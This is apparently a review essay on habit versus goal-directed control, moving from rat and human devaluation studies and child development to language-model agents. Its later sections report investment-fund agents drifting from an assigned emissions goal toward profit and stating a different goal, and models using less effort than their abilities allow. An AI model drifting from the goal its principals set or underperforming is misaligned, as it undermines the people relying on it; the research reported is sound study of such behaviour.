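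Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found an extra stage at the start of learning. They trained rats to press a lever for food on an interval schedule, then devalued the food by letting them eat their fill. Devaluation didn't reduce pressing after 2 or 8 daily sessions, did after 16, and no longer did after 31. When the researchers added an unfamiliar lever, rats with 2 sessions pressed both levers about equally, while those with 31 almost always chose the trained one. The early insensitivity therefore wasn't an ordinary habit, and Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the rats were still exploring.

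Pressing anything that looks like a lever is a crude rule, so this is the closest any of the rat studies comes to finding heuristics first. But the evidence is weaker than the sequence suggests. The three less-trained groups pressed about equally often when they were full of the training food, but when they were full of ordinary chow, the rats with 2 or 8 sessions pressed much less than the third group. Devaluation may have had little effect on those rats because they pressed so little even without it. The rats with 31 sessions were also the same animals tested after 16, so they had already experienced the lever without food. Iguchi and colleagues call the result exceptional and note that other studies found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training.

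### Trying to train habits in adults

For years the evidence that people follow the same order came from one experiment with 31 participants, which Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues published in 2009. The participants saw abstract images and pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days didn't.

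De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so that pressing the pedal on that side no longer had a purpose. The extra training didn't make people more likely to keep pressing that pedal. The result was the same in a version that used loud noise instead of shocks and in a game in which some rewards lost their value.

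The last two experiments copied Tricomi's. In one of them, one group averaged 2,105 presses in one day and the other averaged 11,407 over three days. Both groups reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by about the same amount, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that the groups did not differ. People with more training agreed more often that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Pressing can therefore feel more automatic and still depend on whether the person wants the snack.

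In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment on a larger scale, with more than 300 people in five samples across four laboratories. Longer training had no significant effect in any sample. When they combined their data with the earlier experiments, the effect of devaluation was slightly smaller after three days of training than after one, but chance could easily explain the difference.

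The averages combined two groups of people. When Pool and colleagues sorted 306 participants by how much their pressing had changed, 94 had responded to devaluation and 212 had responded little or not at all. The unresponsive group made up 68% of those with one day of training and 71% of those with three. The researchers suggest that the task produces habits so quickly that most people already had one after a single day, in which case further training would have little effect.

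They also found the textbook pattern among people who reported little anxiety and worry, whereas the more anxious participants seemed to act out of habit from the start. But this analysis was exploratory and covered only the 199 people who completed all the questionnaires.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that most of these apparent habits weren't habits. A participant who is full may still press for popcorn to eat later, or because pressing is less boring than doing nothing. That person is still acting for an outcome, though not the one the researchers had in mind. To remove such reasons, the team used money as the reward and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Longer training again had no effect on their 107 students, but this time most participants adjusted their behaviour.

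Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In a new analysis of Pool and colleagues' data, people also looked more habitual when devaluation had worked less well on them. The link with anxiety didn't appear in the new experiment. These results strongly challenge the idea that people form habits in a day. However, money may encourage people to think about what they are doing, so the new task could hide habits that the snack task would reveal.

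Other methods do reveal something like habits in adults. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, people gave old, practised responses when they had to answer very quickly but responded correctly when they had more time. The old response was still there, but slower, goal-directed control overrode it when time allowed. The Sokoban agent's greedy push is similar, because it often disappears when the agent has to wait before moving. A devaluation test that allows plenty of time could therefore miss habits that training has created.

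*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, despite more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude between a third and half of the participants. So practice can create habits in people, but it doesn't reliably do so in the way the rat experiments suggest.

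The test is also hard to interpret because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, it defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites. Someone who keeps pressing for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may be bad at using what they know about outcomes, and their pressing looks the same either way.

### Children, and the different meanings of growing up

Young children seem to develop in the opposite order. In a 2008 study by Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson, children aged one to four touched pictures on a screen to watch cartoon clips. The researchers then showed them one of the clips repeatedly until it lost its appeal, and let them touch the pictures again without playing any clips. Children over two touched the picture for that clip less often than the other picture, but children under two did not.

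The toddlers behaved like overtrained rats, but with little practice. They may not yet have been able to connect a picture with the clip it produced and with how much they now wanted to see that clip. The experiment is therefore better evidence that goal-directed control develops during early childhood than that the toddlers had formed habits.

In 2016, Johannes Decker, Ross Otto, Nathaniel Daw and Catherine Hartley studied people aged 8 to 25 with a game that separates model-based from model-free choices without devaluing anything. The player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On either planet, the player picks an alien that may have treasure. If the first spaceship makes a rare trip to the second planet and the player finds treasure there, a model-free player takes the first spaceship again because that choice has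 just led to a reward. A model-based player switches to the second spaceship, which is more likely to return to that planet.

Children aged 8 to 12 mostly repeated rewarded choices and showed no clear sign of using what they knew about where the spaceships usually went. Model-based choices appeared in adolescents and were stronger in adults. All age groups showed model-free learning.

Goal-directed control thus appears at about age two in the cartoon task and in the teens in the spaceship game. This difference makes sense because the cartoon task has one step with a certain result, while the spaceship game requires a player to reason backwards through a chance event. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found that the model size at which Qwen-3 planned depended on the task.

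The two kinds of test may also measure different things. According to de Wit and colleagues, adults who make more model-based choices in games like this one also respond better to devaluation, but their model-free scores don't predict habits. In the phone game, people with higher model-free scores were more goal-directed, though that analysis was exploratory. The children's repeated choices are therefore good evidence of model-free learning but weaker evidence of habit in the animal researchers' sense.

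These results need not conflict with the rat studies, because learning a task is a different process from growing up. An adult rat that meets a new lever already has brain systems for both goal-directed and habitual control, and practice shifts the balance between them, whereas a small child is still developing those systems. A person could therefore develop goal-directed control late in childhood and still, as an adult, begin almost every new task with it before forming habits.

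Evolution adds a third timescale. Animals with very simple nervous systems react to light or touch without any sign of planning, so reflexes probably evolved before goal-directed action. But experiments on how individual rats or children learn can't show whether planning evolved from those reflexes.

### How to devalue a reward for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by using software tools, and receives the results as new text. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (November 2026) proposed a devaluation experiment on such agents to test whether compulsive behaviour in people is better explained by weak goal-directed control or by overly strong habits.

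In this design, researchers would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one for much longer, by rewarding certain responses to certain cues. They would then devalue one outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome was now worthless. In the final test, the agent would receive no feedback, just as a rat gets no food for pressing the lever during its test.

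Copying an agent exactly and changing its activations would help with a problem that has troubled the studies of people, which is how to distinguish a strong habit from weak control. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Both copies keep responding for the worthless outcome | Only the copy with long training does |
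| Check what the agent knows about which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is good |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent keeps responding | The agent responds to the outcome's value again |

The third test is the most important because language models are trained on text about habits. An agent might stop after short training and persist after long training because that text describes people and rats doing so. Schulz and Scheuber would check for this by giving an untrained copy a written description of the training history and seeing whether it behaves the same way. Silencing a pathway avoids this problem because it leaves the agent's input unchanged. But it works only if researchers can separate the parts that produce habits from those that produce goal-directed control, and Llama's arithmetic neurons show how entangled a network's mechanisms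 can be.

Devaluing a reward is also harder with a language-model agent. A rat tastes its pellet, but in ordinary RL the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and the model may never see it. An agent could then learn the right response without representing any outcome that researchers could devalue. Researchers would need to use an outcome that the agent observes, such as a voucher it can later exchange. If they then told the agent that the voucher was worthless, it might stop collecting vouchers because it was trained to follow instructions, even if it would otherwise have continued out of habit.

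Schulz and Scheuber describe this experiment but don't report running it. The nearest result they cite is that the choices GPT-3, an early language model, made in a text-based game looked model-based. They also examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had tested whether the model was merely continuing what it had read.

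In an earlier experiment, the same researchers trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, so whether actions earn the rewards changes the lasting effects of training. Animal researchers also consider this link between actions and rewards important for goal-directed control. But the experiment didn't change the value of the reward, so it doesn't show whether either copy had a habit.

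### Agents that keep pursuing an earlier goal

Language-model agents can persist with an old task in a way that looks a lot like habit. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage an investment fund with the main goal of reducing carbon emissions. In one setting, the agents first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then switch back to reducing emissions. The researchers varied the profit phase from a few simulated quarters to 64.

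They measured two kinds of drift from the main goal. The score for drift through action is the share of its budget that an agent invests in low-emission stocks when emissions are its goal from the start, minus the share it invests in them after a profit phase. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score for drift through inaction measures how far the agent fails to sell the high-emission stocks it already holds.

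Drift increased with the length of the profit phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only a little drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead filled the phase with nonsense replies in the agents' own turns, more of these replies made the agents more likely to keep failing at the task, which suggests that agents continue patterns from their earlier replies. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations between this effect and the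 original drift weren't statistically significant.

More repetition made it harder for the agents to change their behavior, as overtraining does for rats. But the agents' weights didn't change during the experiment. The repetition served as examples in the prompt, so a new conversation would have removed the effect, whereas a rat retains what it learned in training when it is tested. The agents also kept receiving information about prices and their holdings, so the experiment didn't test past learning alone.

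The agents' statements about their goals are also evidence against habit. In the runs where messages from colleagues and investors also pushed for profit, Arike and colleagues asked the agent at the end to state its goal. The models that drifted more were also more likely to state a goal different from the one they had been given. An agent that has come to treat profit as its goal may be choosing stocks for their outcomes, though the wrong ones. The evidence for habit would be clearer if an agent could state the correct goal and still bought the old stocks. The study shows persistence that resembles habit, and possibly a change of goal, but it doesn't test for habit. These models date from 2024, and the researchers advise against using the test to compare newer ones because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

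### Effort, and a useless key

Two recent tests of goal-directedness measure something different again. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the model's abilities − random score)

If random choices would build a tower 14 cm high and a model's abilities should allow 18 cm, a model that builds one of 17 cm has achieved 3 cm of the possible 4 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

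To measure each model's abilities, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. One part was to estimate a block's height from measurements with random errors, which a careful model would repeat several times. Every model took more measurements when estimating the height was the whole task than when it had to choose blocks for a tower. Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks.

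This shows that the models often made less effort than they could have, but not why they acted as they did. A model with an excellent habit could score 1 without considering any outcome. Everitt and colleagues recognise a related problem with an additional measure, the number of times a model measures a block. A high count may not reflect persistence towards a goal, because a language model can get stuck repeating the same output.

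*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes written out as text. The agent did no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent with a fixed preference for certain directions would have done worse on some of the changed mazes, so this agent's moves depend on where the goal is. Probes could also decode an approximate map and several planned moves from its activations, though this doesn't show that the agent used them.

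The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the agent collected it in 67% of runs.

Going for a key because keys usually matter is a heuristic, and it resembles a habit because the sight of the key seems to trigger the response. But the researchers didn't first train this agent to collect keys for a reward and then make the keys worthless. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may sometimes have expected to need the key, in which case it was planning from a mistaken belief about the maze. Telling it that there was no door might have been enough to make it ignore the key.
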